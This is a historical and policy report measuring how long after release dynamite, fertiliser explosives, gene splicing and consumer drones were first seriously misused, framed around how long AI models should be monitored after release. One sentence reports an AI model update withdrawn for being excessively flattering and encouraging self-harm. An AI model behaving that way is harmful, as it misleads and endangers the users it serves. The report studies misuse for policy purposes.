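# How long harmful uses of dual-use technologies took to surface after release

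## What counts as release, misuse and discovery

A dual-use technology has both useful and harmful uses, and years can pass between when outsiders first get hold of it and when anyone learns of its worst use. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, the Soviet Union had started a biological weapons programme using recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, before biologists met at Asilomar in early 1975 to debate the safety of the new technique. Western experts did not persuade their own governments that Soviet weapons work was real until 1989–1991, as Davis (1999) recounts in *Nuclear blindness*.

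The harmful use of gene splicing began within two or three years of the first experiments and then stayed hidden for about fifteen more, so the time it took to surface can reasonably be counted in two ways. Many claims about how quickly people misuse a new technology have the same ambiguity. This matters now because AI developers and regulators have to decide how long to watch a model after its release. No established dataset seems to record the dates, so a comparison of seven technologies, from dynamite in the 1860s to today's coding agents, has to rely on dates collected case by case.

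### Four dates and the intervals between them

Each case has up to four dates. The first is the release date, when people outside the organisation that made the technology could first obtain it. The second is the date of the first serious misuse, meaning a deliberate use that did grave harm. The third is recognition, when people able to act on the misuse learn of it. The fourth is the response, meaning the first law, product change or enforcement action aimed at the misuse.

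| Interval | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Onset lag | Release | First serious misuse |
| Detection lag | First serious misuse | Recognition by people able to act |
| Total lag | Release | Recognition by people able to act |
| Response lag | Recognition | First law, product change or enforcement aimed at the misuse |

The total lag, onset plus detection, is the time a harmful use took to surface. It can mislead when quoted without its two parts. Suppose two technologies each have a total lag of ten years. Criminals abuse one in its first year, and nobody notices for nine years. They leave the other alone for nine and a half years, and the police catch the first attack within months. Better detection would have helped greatly in the first case, but in the second the only remedy was to keep watching for a decade.

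Recognition rarely falls on a single day. In the Soviet case, a defector told the West about the biological weapons program in 1989, and the first foreign inspectors arrived in January 1991. When recognition spans a range of dates, the lag is also a range. The response lag counts only what people did after recognition, because a law can be in force before anyone breaks it. The treaty banning biological weapons, for example, took effect in 1975 but did not expose the Soviet breach.

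### Which harms count

Misuse means the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm, which excludes accidents and unintended side effects. Earlier work on AI uses a similar definition. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) covers practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society" but not indirect threats, such as those that mass unemployment might bring. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) excludes careless use and unsafe defects. Some legislation uses a broader definition. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, which could include a customer who misreads the manual and intends no harm.

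Under the working rule, a misuse is serious if it killed or badly injured someone, victimised at least a hundred people, or caused losses above a million dollars. The hundred-person test covers harms such as fake intimate images, which may kill nobody and are hard to value in money. The thresholds are arbitrary and give some odd results. For example, swindling a hundred people out of ten dollars each counts as serious, but blackmailing ninety may not. Still, two people applying the thresholds to the same record will usually pick the same date. The AI Act's definition of "serious incident" has no such thresholds. It also includes malfunctions, so a list of first serious incidents would tend to start earlier than a list of first serious misuses.

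Accidents don't count as misuse, however serious they are. In October 2015 a family friend was landing a drone in Stourport-on-Severn, England, when it clipped a tree and spun out of control, and its propeller cut through a toddler's eye. The BBC's *Toddler's eyeball sliced in half by drone propeller* gives his age as eighteen months and quotes his surgeon, who thought many more such injuries "inevitable". The date comes from Newser's *Errant Drone Cuts Toddler's Eyeball in Half* (2015), which on 1 December placed the accident seven weeks earlier. The injury was serious enough to count, but the pilot was trying to land. Almost any machine causes accidents like this as soon as careless people own it. Counting them would shorten nearly every lag and reveal little about how soon people with bad intentions start using a technology.

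A secret weapons programme presents the opposite difficulty, because the intent is clear but no harm is known. Iraq's biological weapons programme, which Iraq said went back at least to 1974, used equipment from civilian plants such as vaccine factories. Davis reports that Iraq said it had readied 25 missiles with biological warheads by the end of 1990. The programme has no known victims, so it fails every test for serious misuse, as the Soviet one does.

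*Name it to tame it*, an explainer from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, separates danger from damage in AI: an event that results in actual harm is an "incident", and one that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". By that distinction a hidden arsenal is a hazard, and a terrible one, but treating it as serious misuse would mean guessing at casualties that never occurred. It is more honest to record the start of the weapons programme as a separate date and leave the date of the first serious misuse open. That date can stay open even after people have died. Anthrax spores from a Soviet plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people in 1979, but Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, describe the release as accidental, which makes the outbreak an accident inside a weapons programme.

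Harm from ordinary use is the hardest of the three to leave out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, puts the number of AI companion app users in the tens of millions and notes that a small share of them show signs of increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. It classes this under systemic risks, separate from malicious use. Because nobody set out to make these people lonely, the case does not count under the rule.

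The excluded kind of harm has no clear first victim or start date, and it may well take longer to surface than any attack. Lags drawn only from deliberate misuse will therefore tend to understate how long someone would need to watch a technology to catch everything that can go wrong. A borderline case is a company that learns its product hurts some users and keeps selling it unchanged. Some would call that harm deliberate. The distinction is a fine one, but this report excludes such cases because the company's aim is the sale and the harm is a by-product.

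Each misuse that counts also needs a date. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In its example, a criminal sends deceptive emails written with an AI model. The initial harm comes when he gets into a company's files, and the impact may come much later, if he sells what he found to a foreign state. The initial harm is the better date to use, since impacts can continue for years. A theft is dated to the day it happened, even if the resulting million-dollar loss came to light long afterwards.

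Each case also needs the date of its first minor misuse, meaning a deliberate harmful use that falls below the threshold. The threshold is arbitrary, so if a technology's onset lag is eight years by the strict rule and six months by the loose one, readers should know that the answer depends on which rule is used. The gap between the two dates is also warning time, when somebody had shown what the technology could do but few people had yet suffered from it. Minor misuse dates need care when compared across long periods. A petty crime with explosives in the 1870s may have left no trace, whereas a malicious use of a chatbot can be on the internet within the hour, so recent technologies will look more quickly abused than older ones partly because the record is better.

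"Minor" refers only to harm already done, so a programme to load missiles with plague counts as a minor misuse if no missile has been fired.

### Where the clock starts

An inventor may have a working device years before the patent, the patent may come before the first sale, and a version cheap enough for ordinary buyers may arrive decades after that. Release here means the first sale, or whatever else first put the technology in outsiders' hands, because until then only the maker's own people could misuse it. The AI Act's "placing on the market" is similar. It means first making a system or model available on the EU market, paid or free, but only in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist's upload might never count.

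The count should arguably start later than the first sale. An article from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, cites the scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin's thesis that most violent groups adopt a technology only after it has become cheap, available, proven and easy to use. If she is right, few such groups would have bothered with a technology before its mass-market version, and counting those early years makes it look safer than it was once it became common.

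The same article supplies the counterexample. In 1984 Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan leader from Texas, set up a computer bulletin board, a dial-up forerunner of the online forum, to spread white supremacist material. Fewer than one American in ten owned a computer. How fast extremists took to social media then depends wholly on what one calls the release of social media. The first public bulletin board opened in 1978, which puts Beam about six years behind it. Start the clock with Facebook in 2004 and he is twenty years early, with a negative lag. (His board was a minor misuse under the rule, since propaganda on its own meets none of the three tests.)

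The lag can reasonably be counted from either first availability or the mass-market date. Counting from first availability captures pioneers like Beam, whom an early warning system exists to catch. The mass-market date is a better guide to when ordinary criminals can be expected. Where the two dates are far apart, it is better to state both lags, because a single one doesn't show which date was used.

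The release date of an AI model can also be unclear, though on a smaller scale. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 but held back the larger versions for fear of misuse, then released them in stages. Shevlane and Dafoe note that two master's students at Brown University meanwhile replicated the model and published their own version, so OpenAI did not fully control when the technology became available. In 2023 Meta gave its Llama model to researchers on request, and somebody leaked it online within a week, according to Bernardi and colleagues. Under the definition above, Llama was released when Meta gave it to researchers, although would-be criminals got access only with the leak.

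### Cases without an ending

Some technologies have no known serious misuse yet. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning that the lag is at least as long as the time since release, but its full length is unknown.

Suppose three products came out in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Somebody seriously misused the first in 2018 and the second in 2023, but nobody had seriously misused the third by the end of 2026. The known lags are two and three years, an average of two and a half. Leaving out the third product, or entering its lag as two years, pushes the average down, because the cases with the longest lags are the most likely not to have happened yet when the count is made. If the first serious misuse of the third product comes in 2034, its lag is ten years and the true average is five, double the first estimate.

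A case can also be censored because misuse has happened but nobody able to act has found out. From outside, it looks the same as a case with no misuse. In 1985, a list of known weapons programmes using recombinant DNA would have left out the Soviet one, which was then about ten years old.

### What a quiet period proves

With every new AI model, developers and regulators must decide how long to continue post-deployment monitoring, which means watching how the model is used, and with what effects, after its release. Monitoring costs money and intrudes on users, so there is steady pressure to relax it after some months without trouble. Whether that is sensible depends on how soon serious misuse occurred in comparable past cases.

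Suppose, as an invented example, that among technologies that people eventually misused seriously, one in ten saw the first such misuse within a year of release. A regulator could then learn very little from a quiet first year, because the other nine had one too. If nine in ten had been seriously misused within a year, a quiet first year would be reassuring. Bengio's team describe a related problem, the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. Knowing how long misuse usually takes to surface would not remove the dilemma, but it would give policymakers some idea of how long they are likely to wait.

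It also matters who can notice misuse. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, where the provider can see and stop use. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that training produced, and run the model out of the developer's sight. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release one-directional, since a developer can open up a closed model later but cannot take back an open one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI products. In April 2025 the company reversed an update to its hosted GPT-4o after outsiders found it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. It did not have that option with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million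 times a month.

A year without reports of misuse is weaker evidence that none occurred for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. The provider of a hosted model can search its logs for abuse. The developer of an open-weight model has to wait until a victim, a journalist or the police find something, and even then may be unable to tell whether its model was involved.

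## Dynamite, 1867 to 1883

Alfred Nobel, a Swedish chemist and manufacturer, patented dynamite in 1867. Chemists already knew that its active ingredient, nitroglycerin, was a far stronger explosive than gunpowder, but the liquid could explode when knocked and had killed many of the people who made and carried it. Nobel mixed it with an absorbent solid to make an explosive that miners and builders could pack, ship and handle in reasonable safety. This report uses 1867 as the release date because the first sales came in or close to that year, and a difference of a few months hardly affects lags measured in years.

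Dynamite spread quickly because mines and railways wanted it and rivals could copy it. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of scholars' reviews of Audrey Kurth Cronin's book *Power to the People*, repeats her estimate of as many as 125 varieties. Nobel tried to keep control through patents and his own factories abroad, without much success. Governments hesitated to restrict such a popular product, even after a wave of accidents and attacks. Armies were less interested because dynamite exploded too violently for long-range guns.

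### The barrel at Bremerhaven

On 11 December 1875 a very heavy barrel labelled as caviar exploded at Bremerhaven, the port of Bremen, as dockers loaded it onto the steamer *Mosel*, which was about to leave for New York. It blew up beside a crowd seeing off the passengers. Oestmann (2015), in *Die Uhrmacherkunst im Dienste des Verbrechens*, gives 59 dead, 29 missing and about 200 wounded. Later accounts usually put the deaths at 81.

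The barrel belonged to Alexander Keith, a Scottish-born swindler who had grown up in Canada and was travelling as William King Thomas. He was nearly bankrupt and planned to insure cargo, get off at Southampton, let the ship sink in mid-Atlantic and collect the money. He had bought the explosive openly under another false name. In March 1875 he visited a factory in Cologne, posing as Mr Garcie, a mine owner from Jamaica who needed to break hard rock, and bought 700 pounds of Lithofracteur, one of the many variants of dynamite. The clockmaker who built his timer found him a little odd but believed the part was for a silk mill.

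Keith had tried at least twice before. In June 1875 he insured a case said to hold £9,000 and put a bomb aboard another steamer, the *Rhein*, which reached New York undamaged because the mechanism had jammed. He stored the barrel there as polishing paste. That autumn he took two more cases to Liverpool, supposedly full of dollar coins, but the insurers and the shipping line insisted on counting the money first. He sailed with the cases anyway, and Oestmann thinks he probably dropped the explosive into the sea. Nobody seems to have suspected a bomb on either occasion. The June attempt is the earliest known minor misuse of dynamite, and it would have given six months' warning if anyone besides Keith had known about it.

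The December bomb went off early by accident. Keith had planned the explosion for the tenth day of the voyage, but according to Oestmann, the dockers set the barrel down too hard or let it slip while hoisting it. The explosion still counts as misuse because Keith had already sent an armed bomb to a ship with some 200 people on board. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, by contrast, was not part of an attack.

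The same accident exposed the crime. About six hours after the explosion, people heard groans from a locked first-class cabin and found Keith inside with two bullets in him. The police suspected him almost at once, and he made a partial confession before he died on 16 December. Two days later a writer in The Spectator, a London weekly, called the insurance plot a crime "the like of which the world has probably never heard of".

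Detection therefore took hours or at most days. If the bomb had worked as planned, the plot might never have been detected. Seven steamers had vanished without trace between 1851 and 1873, and with no radio and no survivors, people could only assume accidents. After Bremerhaven, some suspected Keith of sinking the *City of Boston*, which disappeared in January 1870, but this proved false. But an earlier bombing like the one he planned would have left no evidence if it had succeeded, so the eight years from the patent to Bremerhaven are an upper limit on dynamite's onset lag.

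### Dynamite as a political weapon

Political groups took up dynamite later. The People's Will, a Russian revolutionary party formed in 1879, set out to kill Tsar Alexander II. Late that year its members blew up a train in his convoy outside Moscow, and in February 1880 a member who had found work as a carpenter in the Winter Palace set off dynamite below the dining room. The explosion killed eleven people but did not harm the tsar. The group killed him with thrown bombs in St Petersburg in March 1881.

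*Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a review of Cronin's book, treats the assassination as an early use of dynamite. *The Dynamiters*, Whelehan's history of the Irish bombers, calls the bombs homemade. The descriptions are compatible, since the party's chemists made nitroglycerin explosives themselves. They depended more on published chemistry than on Nobel's factories, so restricting sales alone might not have stopped them.

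Irish republicans, known as Fenians, opened their own campaign in Britain the same winter. On 14 January 1881 a bomb at Salford Barracks killed a seven-year-old boy who was walking past with his mother. By February 1885, when the campaign tapered off, it had killed four people and injured 86. Many of its early bombs contained gunpowder, although historians often call it the dynamite campaign. *The Terrorist Cell* (Osborne, 2013), a doctoral thesis that draws on police and Home Office files, lists five attacks in 1881. The bombers used gunpowder in three of them, at the Mansion House in London, a Liverpool police barracks and a police station near Edinburgh. Investigators inferred from the damage at Salford that the bomb there was dynamite, but Osborne allows that it may have been gunpowder. Only the Liverpool Town Hall bomb in June was certainly dynamite, and it injured nobody. One of the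 Mansion House bombers complained that year that nobody could buy an ounce of dynamite anywhere in England.

By 1883 the bombers had solved their supply problem. All six attacks and attempts that Osborne lists between January and April involved dynamite. One group bought chemicals in Britain and smuggled them to Cork to make nitroglycerin, and another set up a small nitroglycerin works behind a paint shop in Birmingham. If the Salford bomb was gunpowder, the first serious dynamite attack of the Irish campaign came only in January 1883, when an explosion at a Glasgow gasworks badly injured nine people.

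| Date | Event | Years after 1867 | Serious misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1875 | Keith's bomb on the *Rhein* fails | 8 | No |
| December 1875 | Bremerhaven, about 80 dead | 8 | Yes |
| End of 1879 | People's Will blows up a train near Moscow | 12 | No |
| February 1880 | Winter Palace, 11 dead | 13 | Yes |
| January 1881 | Salford Barracks, one dead | 14 | Yes, if it was dynamite |
| March 1881 | Killing of Alexander II | 14 | Yes |
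| January 1883 | Glasgow gasworks, nine badly injured | 16 | Yes |

### Eight years or fourteen

Under the working rule, dynamite's onset lag is eight years. The lag to the first political campaign is twelve years if the campaign began with the train bombing outside Moscow, or fourteen if it began with the Fenians.

Oestmann thinks Keith got the idea of a bomb in insured cargo from the American Civil War, when he helped Confederate agents in Canada while the Confederates were blowing up Union shipping with gunpowder. Keith worked alone, for money, and had to persuade only a few tradesmen. The eight-year figure is partly luck, because one such person among thousands of customers was enough, and he could have turned up in 1870 or in 1885.

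A bombing campaign needs a movement that has decided to use bombs, and that took longer. The Fenians' armed rising in Ireland collapsed in 1867, the year of Nobel's patent. Whelehan describes how a faction based in the United States came to believe that insurrection hurt the Irish more than it hurt the authorities, and argued for "skirmishing", meaning attacks on British cities using the latest science. Anarchist delegates at a congress in Bern proposed "propaganda of the deed", the doctrine that a violent act publicises a cause, and another congress in London endorsed it in 1881, a few months after the tsar's death. In her reply to the reviewers, Cronin traces the doctrine to the Italian revolutionary Carlo Pisacane in 1857, ten years before dynamite.

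The doctrine and the explosive both existed by 1867, but organised groups took more than a decade to combine them. Limited supply explains part of the delay, at least in England, which fits Cronin's view that violent groups wait until a technology is common. But the timing also depended on a failed rising in Ireland and on arguments among exiles in New York, which nobody could have predicted by studying dynamite.

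### Two British laws

Parliament passed the *Explosives Act* in June 1875, the month of Keith's attempt on the *Rhein*. The act covered dynamite and nitroglycerin by name and came into force on 1 January 1876, three weeks after the Bremerhaven explosion, but it was not a response to misuse. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Home Secretary, Sir William Harcourt, said in April 1883 that the act dealt with careless handling and not with people who held explosives "with a criminal object". Any private person could keep 15 pounds of dynamite, so ten lodgers in one house could lawfully hold 150. Registered premises could hold 60 pounds, and local authorities could not refuse a registration. Harcourt said that a man in custody for making nitroglycerin in Birmingham could, on his release, demand a licence to keep 60 pounds of dynamite. Under an act of 1861, making or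 possessing explosives in order to commit a felony carried only two years in prison.

Harcourt's bill became the Explosive Substances Act 1883. Anyone who maliciously caused an explosion likely to endanger life faced penal servitude for life, even if nobody was hurt. Plotting an explosion, or possessing explosives for one, carried up to twenty years. Possessing explosives in suspicious circumstances carried up to fourteen years, unless the accused could show a lawful purpose. The act covered ingredients as well as finished explosives, because otherwise a bomber could stay within the law until he mixed them.

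Both Houses passed the bill on 9 April 1883, the night Harcourt introduced it, and it became law the next day. The Spectator's *News of the Week* column remarked that nobody in the Commons seriously challenged it. In the Lords, as Hansard shows, the Conservative leader Lord Salisbury objected that ministers were making permanent law in a panic, and that photographers and manufacturers kept many of the substances it covered. He would have accepted a temporary act. The Lord Chancellor replied that the remedy had to be permanent because the explosives would remain even if this conspiracy ended. The act is still in force in amended form.

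Ministers also issued new orders requiring anyone who stored dynamite to have a certificate from the police or the magistrates. In May, an MP asked Harcourt whether bombers had been buying from dealers. According to Hansard, Harcourt answered that nobody knew how people got dynamite, and that this was what was wrong with the old law. The same MP suggested that sales of explosives had halved in some mining districts. Harcourt replied that almost all the complaints came from manufacturers. But in July, according to Hansard, lead miners and others in South Shropshire also asked for relief, and he refused it.

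Britain responded about seven years and four months after Bremerhaven, and two years and three months after Salford. Counting from Bremerhaven is a little unfair, since British ministers had no strong reason to see a German insurance fraud as a threat at home. Germany was no quicker, passing an imperial law against the criminal use of explosives only in June 1884.

### Did regulation work?

According to Hammes, Cronin believes that regulation reduced dynamite bombings in Europe in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, while the United States failed to regulate and continued to suffer bombings until it dealt with the social grievances behind them. Hammes gives a total of 216 American bombings by anarchists and unionists between 1867 and 1934. In 1908 the *New York Times* was reporting one bombing a month in Chicago, and in 1920 a bomb on Wall Street killed 30 people and wounded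 over 300.

The early British evidence does not fit her claim well. Osborne counts sixteen bombings in London between October 1883 and January 1885, all after the new act and certificates. One, on the Underground, injured 62 people. Three unexploded bombs that police recovered from London stations in 1884 contained American-made dynamite, which English magistrates' certificates did not keep out. Osborne attributes the later decline in Irish violence mainly to the popularity of Home Rule, the movement for Irish self-government, and to British spies high in the Clan na Gael, the Irish-American organisation behind the London attacks.

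The worst years in continental Europe came later still. *No one is safe*, a chapter published by Manchester University Press, describes France as the centre of the anarchist violence of the 1890s. A bomber known as Ravachol inspired attacks there on Paris cafés and the Chamber of Deputies. The chapter links the violence to unemployment, exploitation and radical magazines. If bombings fell after 1900, regulation may have helped, but so may better policing or better wages. A test would need to compare bombings per year in each country before and after its law. A worldwide total would not be enough, because if the 216 American bombings belong to Cronin's worldwide collection of 1,291, more than a thousand took place elsewhere.

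Her best-known finding, also based on those 1,291 bombings, is that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. She reads this as a sign that terrorism followed the spread of production, which is plausible, since explosives are heavy and dangerous to carry far. But a circle with a radius of 150 miles covers about 70,000 square miles, more than England and Wales. Factories also stood near the mines and industrial cities where strikes and radical politics flourished. The finding would be stronger evidence if it came with the share of townspeople who lived equally close to a factory and saw no bombings.

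There is better evidence for the value of alert sellers. In 1875 Keith used a false name and a story about hard rock to buy 700 pounds of explosive from a Cologne factory. Early in 1883 a member of a Fenian cell ordered chemicals for the Birmingham works, and his suppliers apparently grew suspicious and told the police. Detectives secretly searched the shop and watched it round the clock, and police arrested the cell's members before they had exploded anything. The arrests came before Parliament passed the new act.

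Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, objects that almost every quality that attracts terrorists to a technology, such as a low price or ease of use, also attracts everyone else, so clumsy rules can do harm. Cronin replies that she wants a middle way between repression and neglect. That is sensible, but it leaves open how much inconvenience to miners a given reduction in bombings would justify.

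### Ammonium nitrate and fuel oil

In the mid-1950s American mines began blasting with a cheaper alternative to dynamite, a mixture of fuel oil and ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. Farmers and motorists could already buy the ingredients, so the release date here is about 1955, when the mixture became a commercial explosive.

On 24 August 1970 four opponents of the Vietnam War blew up a van loaded with ammonium nitrate and fuel oil outside Sterling Hall at the University of Wisconsin, which housed a mathematics centre funded by the US Army. They killed a physicist, Robert Fassnacht, and injured three other people. The onset lag is therefore about fifteen years, or less if an earlier crime has been forgotten. As with Keith, an earlier attempt had failed. On the previous New Year's Eve, members of the group had dropped bombs of the same mixture from a stolen aeroplane onto an ammunition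 plant, but none exploded.

The worst attack came on 19 April 1995, when Timothy McVeigh destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people with a bomb based on the same fertiliser, though not on exactly the miners' mixture. That was forty years after release and twenty-five after Sterling Hall. Ten years of monitoring from 1955 would have missed both attacks. Congress did not order the registration of people who buy and sell ammonium nitrate until December 2007.

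## Consumer drones

Hobbyists have flown radio-controlled model planes, which are drones in the loose sense of aircraft with no pilot on board, since around the middle of the twentieth century. The models were hard to fly and easy to crash. In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI launched the Phantom, a four-rotor drone (quadcopter) that its engineers had tuned so that a beginner could fly it straight out of the box. It cost less than $2,000. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019) compares that price with the $100,000 to $150,000 for each surveillance drone that a Canadian firm supplied to Libyan rebels in 2011. It also cites an industry estimate that worldwide drone sales rose from 128,000 in 2013 to 1.14 million in 2015.

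Violent groups were using remote-controlled aircraft before the Phantom's release. In 1994 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo fitted a remote-controlled helicopter to spray the nerve gas sarin in an assassination, but crashed it on the second attempt. The next year its members released sarin by hand on the Tokyo subway, killing twelve people. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, flew a drone over northern Israel in 2004 and sent at least three more during the 2006 war, at least one of them carrying explosives. Israel shot three down. Haugstvedt (2024), in *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, treats the 2006 flights as the earliest recorded armed drone attack by a non-state group. But Hezbollah's drones came from Iran, so its flights are better evidence of what a friendly government can supply than of what a customer can do with a shop-bought drone.

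The first known deaths from an Islamic State drone came in October 2016, an onset lag of three years and nine months from the Phantom's release and more than sixty years from the early model planes. The deaths came 22 years after Aum's crash and twelve years after Hezbollah's first drone flight over Israel. These two intervals measure how long groups wanted to misuse unmanned aircraft and mostly could not, rather than a lag after release. The Phantom marks the start of the mass market, but monitoring that began then would have missed two decades of attempts.

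### The Islamic State's drones

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, first used drones for filming. That spring and summer it released propaganda films with aerial shots of suicide bombings, and it filmed Tabqa Air Base in Syria from a drone before capturing the base in August. If scouting for a deadly assault counts as serious misuse, the lag from the Phantom's release is about nineteen months. But the drones only helped with killing that the group was already doing by other means, so October 2016 is the safer date for the first serious misuse.

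The group's buyers worked through a network of ordinary-looking businesses. In 2014 they mainly bought parts for home-built drones, and in 2015 they switched to complete drones. That year Kurdish fighters in Syria shot down several small commercial drones carrying explosives, according to Braun's *Miniature Menace*. In other early attacks the bombs failed to go off, or went off long after coalition soldiers had captured the drones.

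The first deaths occurred when Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq shot down a drone and took it back to their base to examine it. A bomb disguised as a battery exploded, killing two of them and injuring two French soldiers. Braun dates this to 2017, but *The Islamic State's Drone Documents* (Rassler, al-`Ubaydi and Mironova, 2017) dates it to October 2016, and the Pentagon spoke about it publicly on 12 October that year. The drone may have been home-built. Detection took days at most, because the victims were soldiers working alongside a coalition that was already watching for drones.

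After that the attacks multiplied quickly. On 24 January 2017 the Islamic State published a video with nearly a dozen examples of quadcopters dropping bombs fairly accurately, and *A Decade Of Jihadi Organizations' Use Of Drones* (Stalinsky and Sosnow, 2017) reports almost daily attacks in the following weeks. General Raymond Thomas, who led US special operations, recalled that 70 drones flew within 24 hours during the Iraqi advance on Mosul, and that the offensive "nearly came to a screeching halt". At one point twelve were overhead, and the troops could respond only with small arms. Speaking in May 2017, Thomas said this had happened five or six months earlier, which would be November or December 2016, but the version Braun quotes puts it in early 2017. On either date, the group had taken more than two years to go from filming with drones to killing its first two victims with them, and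 then only a few months to nearly halt the offensive.

### Smugglers and cartels

Smugglers were using drones before the Phantom existed. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues date the first detected case to 2011 and report that the US Drug Enforcement Administration detected about 150 drone flights a year carrying drugs across the Mexican border between 2012 and mid-2014. A smuggler only has to land a light, valuable load in the right place, while a bomber also has to make a working weapon. Smuggling on its own meets none of the tests for serious misuse, so it counts as an early minor misuse.

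Mexican cartels took longer to turn drones into weapons. In July 2018 someone used one drone to watch the home of Baja California's public safety secretary and landed another outside his door with two disarmed grenades and a threatening message. The first cartel killing by drone is difficult to date. Haugstvedt could verify 22 cartel attacks in Mexico up to the end of 2023, but Mexican officials report far more without giving details that he could check.

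| Date | Event | Time from the Phantom's launch | Serious misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | First detected smuggling by drone | About 2 years before | No |
| Mid-2014 | Islamic State films and scouts | About 1½ years | Only if scouting counts |
| 2015 | Kurdish fighters shoot down explosive-laden drones | 2 to 3 years | No |
| October 2016 | Hidden bomb kills two Kurdish fighters | 3 years 9 months | Yes |
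| July 2018 | Disarmed grenades at a Mexican official's home | 5½ years | No |
| September 2023 | First, failed attack by al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali | 10 years 8 months | No |

### Early failure and the adoption curve

Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues explain the drone record with a four-stage model they call an adoption curve. In early adoption, a violent group tries a new technology and mostly fails. In iteration, manufacturers improve the product for their ordinary customers, and the group benefits from the improvements while it learns. In breakthrough, the group's success rate jumps. In competition, companies and governments devise countermeasures, and each side tries to stay ahead of the other. The researchers date the early adoption of drones to 1994–2005, iteration to 2005–2014 and breakthrough to 2014–2018.

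Researchers identify four obstacles that held terrorist groups back from using drones until about 2014: short range, poor control, small payloads and high prices. Failed plots encountered these problems. In 2002, supporters in Virginia of the Pakistani militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba bought remote-control equipment, then complained to the seller that it lost its signal after 200 metres, though he had promised five miles. Rezwan Ferdaus, a physics graduate whom the FBI arrested in 2011, planned to fly model planes full of explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol. He believed they could carry up to 20 kilograms, but the ones he obtained could carry only about 2.5. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists from the country's best universities and, at its peak, wealth estimated at more than $1.5 billion, but could not keep a helicopter in the air.

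The terrorists in such episodes were bad at using drones, but they failed mostly because of their equipment, which companies were working hard to improve for consumers who wanted to film with it. DJI did not design the Phantom for bombing, but its payload of less than a kilogram was enough for a small bomb.

According to Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues, analysts were raising the possibility of drone attacks by the late 2000s, but many plots looked so fantastical that defences against small drones were not a priority. The US Department of Homeland Security sent police agencies a warning in July 2015. In October 2016, the month of the first deaths, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published Rassler's *Remotely Piloted Innovation* (2016), a study of terrorism and drones. Duncan Hunter, a Republican congressman, said "We should have seen this coming" after the Islamic State's video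 came out.

In February 2017, RANE's *Beyond the Buzz* (2017) argued that commercial drones would limit the scale of attacks by groups without a state sponsor, and that a home-grown drone attack would probably kill far fewer people than a shooting or a vehicle attack. This forecast held up well for amateurs working alone, but it was a poor guide to what an organised group with workshops and territory could do, as events in Mosul were already showing. By contrast, news coverage of American plots before 2014 spread alarm even when the actual threat was minimal, according to Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage's *On the Horizon* (2025).

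Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear (2020), in *Terrorists and Technological Innovation*, apply the lesson to a 2019 attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, where the gunman's partly 3D-printed weapons jammed three times. They want officials to be "slower to dismiss what seems like bungling". That is good advice, but it can't mean treating every failure as the start of a success. They describe the curve as a frequently repeated pattern, not a deterministic one. A group's first attempt may work very well, or its later attempts may all fail.

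In June 2013, 19 years after Aum Shinrikyo's helicopter crashed, Iraq announced the arrest of Islamic State members who allegedly planned to spray sarin and mustard gas from remote-controlled helicopters. The machines that officials displayed were probably too small for such an attack. In 2019, 25 years after the crash, Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues still described chemical attack by drone as something violent groups had failed to achieve.

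A more basic weakness is that the curve is based on two cases, drones and the Islamic State's use of social media for recruitment, both chosen after the technology had proved useful to violent groups. To find out how often early failure leads to breakthrough, a researcher would have to list the failures first and then follow them all. *Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology* (Chávez and Swed, 2026) describes a dataset on innovation and adoption that might make that possible for drones.

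Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage doubt that the process follows a curve. They borrow the idea of punctuated equilibrium from evolutionary biology, in which species stay much the same for long periods and then change in short bursts. For drones they see a plateau from the 1990s to 2014, a burst led by the Islamic State from 2014 to 2018, and a second plateau until 2024, during which other groups mostly copied the Islamic State. They expected the war in Ukraine to set off another burst. If the process follows a curve, failed attempts should steadily improve and so give some warning of a breakthrough, whereas a burst can come from a war on another continent while local incidents show little change.

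### Which groups adopt drones

The availability of cheap drones does not explain why some groups use them and others don't. Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, separates factors inside a group (its goals, leaders, technical skills, money and territory) from outside factors (technical progress elsewhere, knowledge transfer, and the need to fight a stronger enemy). He considers knowledge transfer the most important outside factor. For instance, the Islamic State's leadership sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its West African branch in late 2024.

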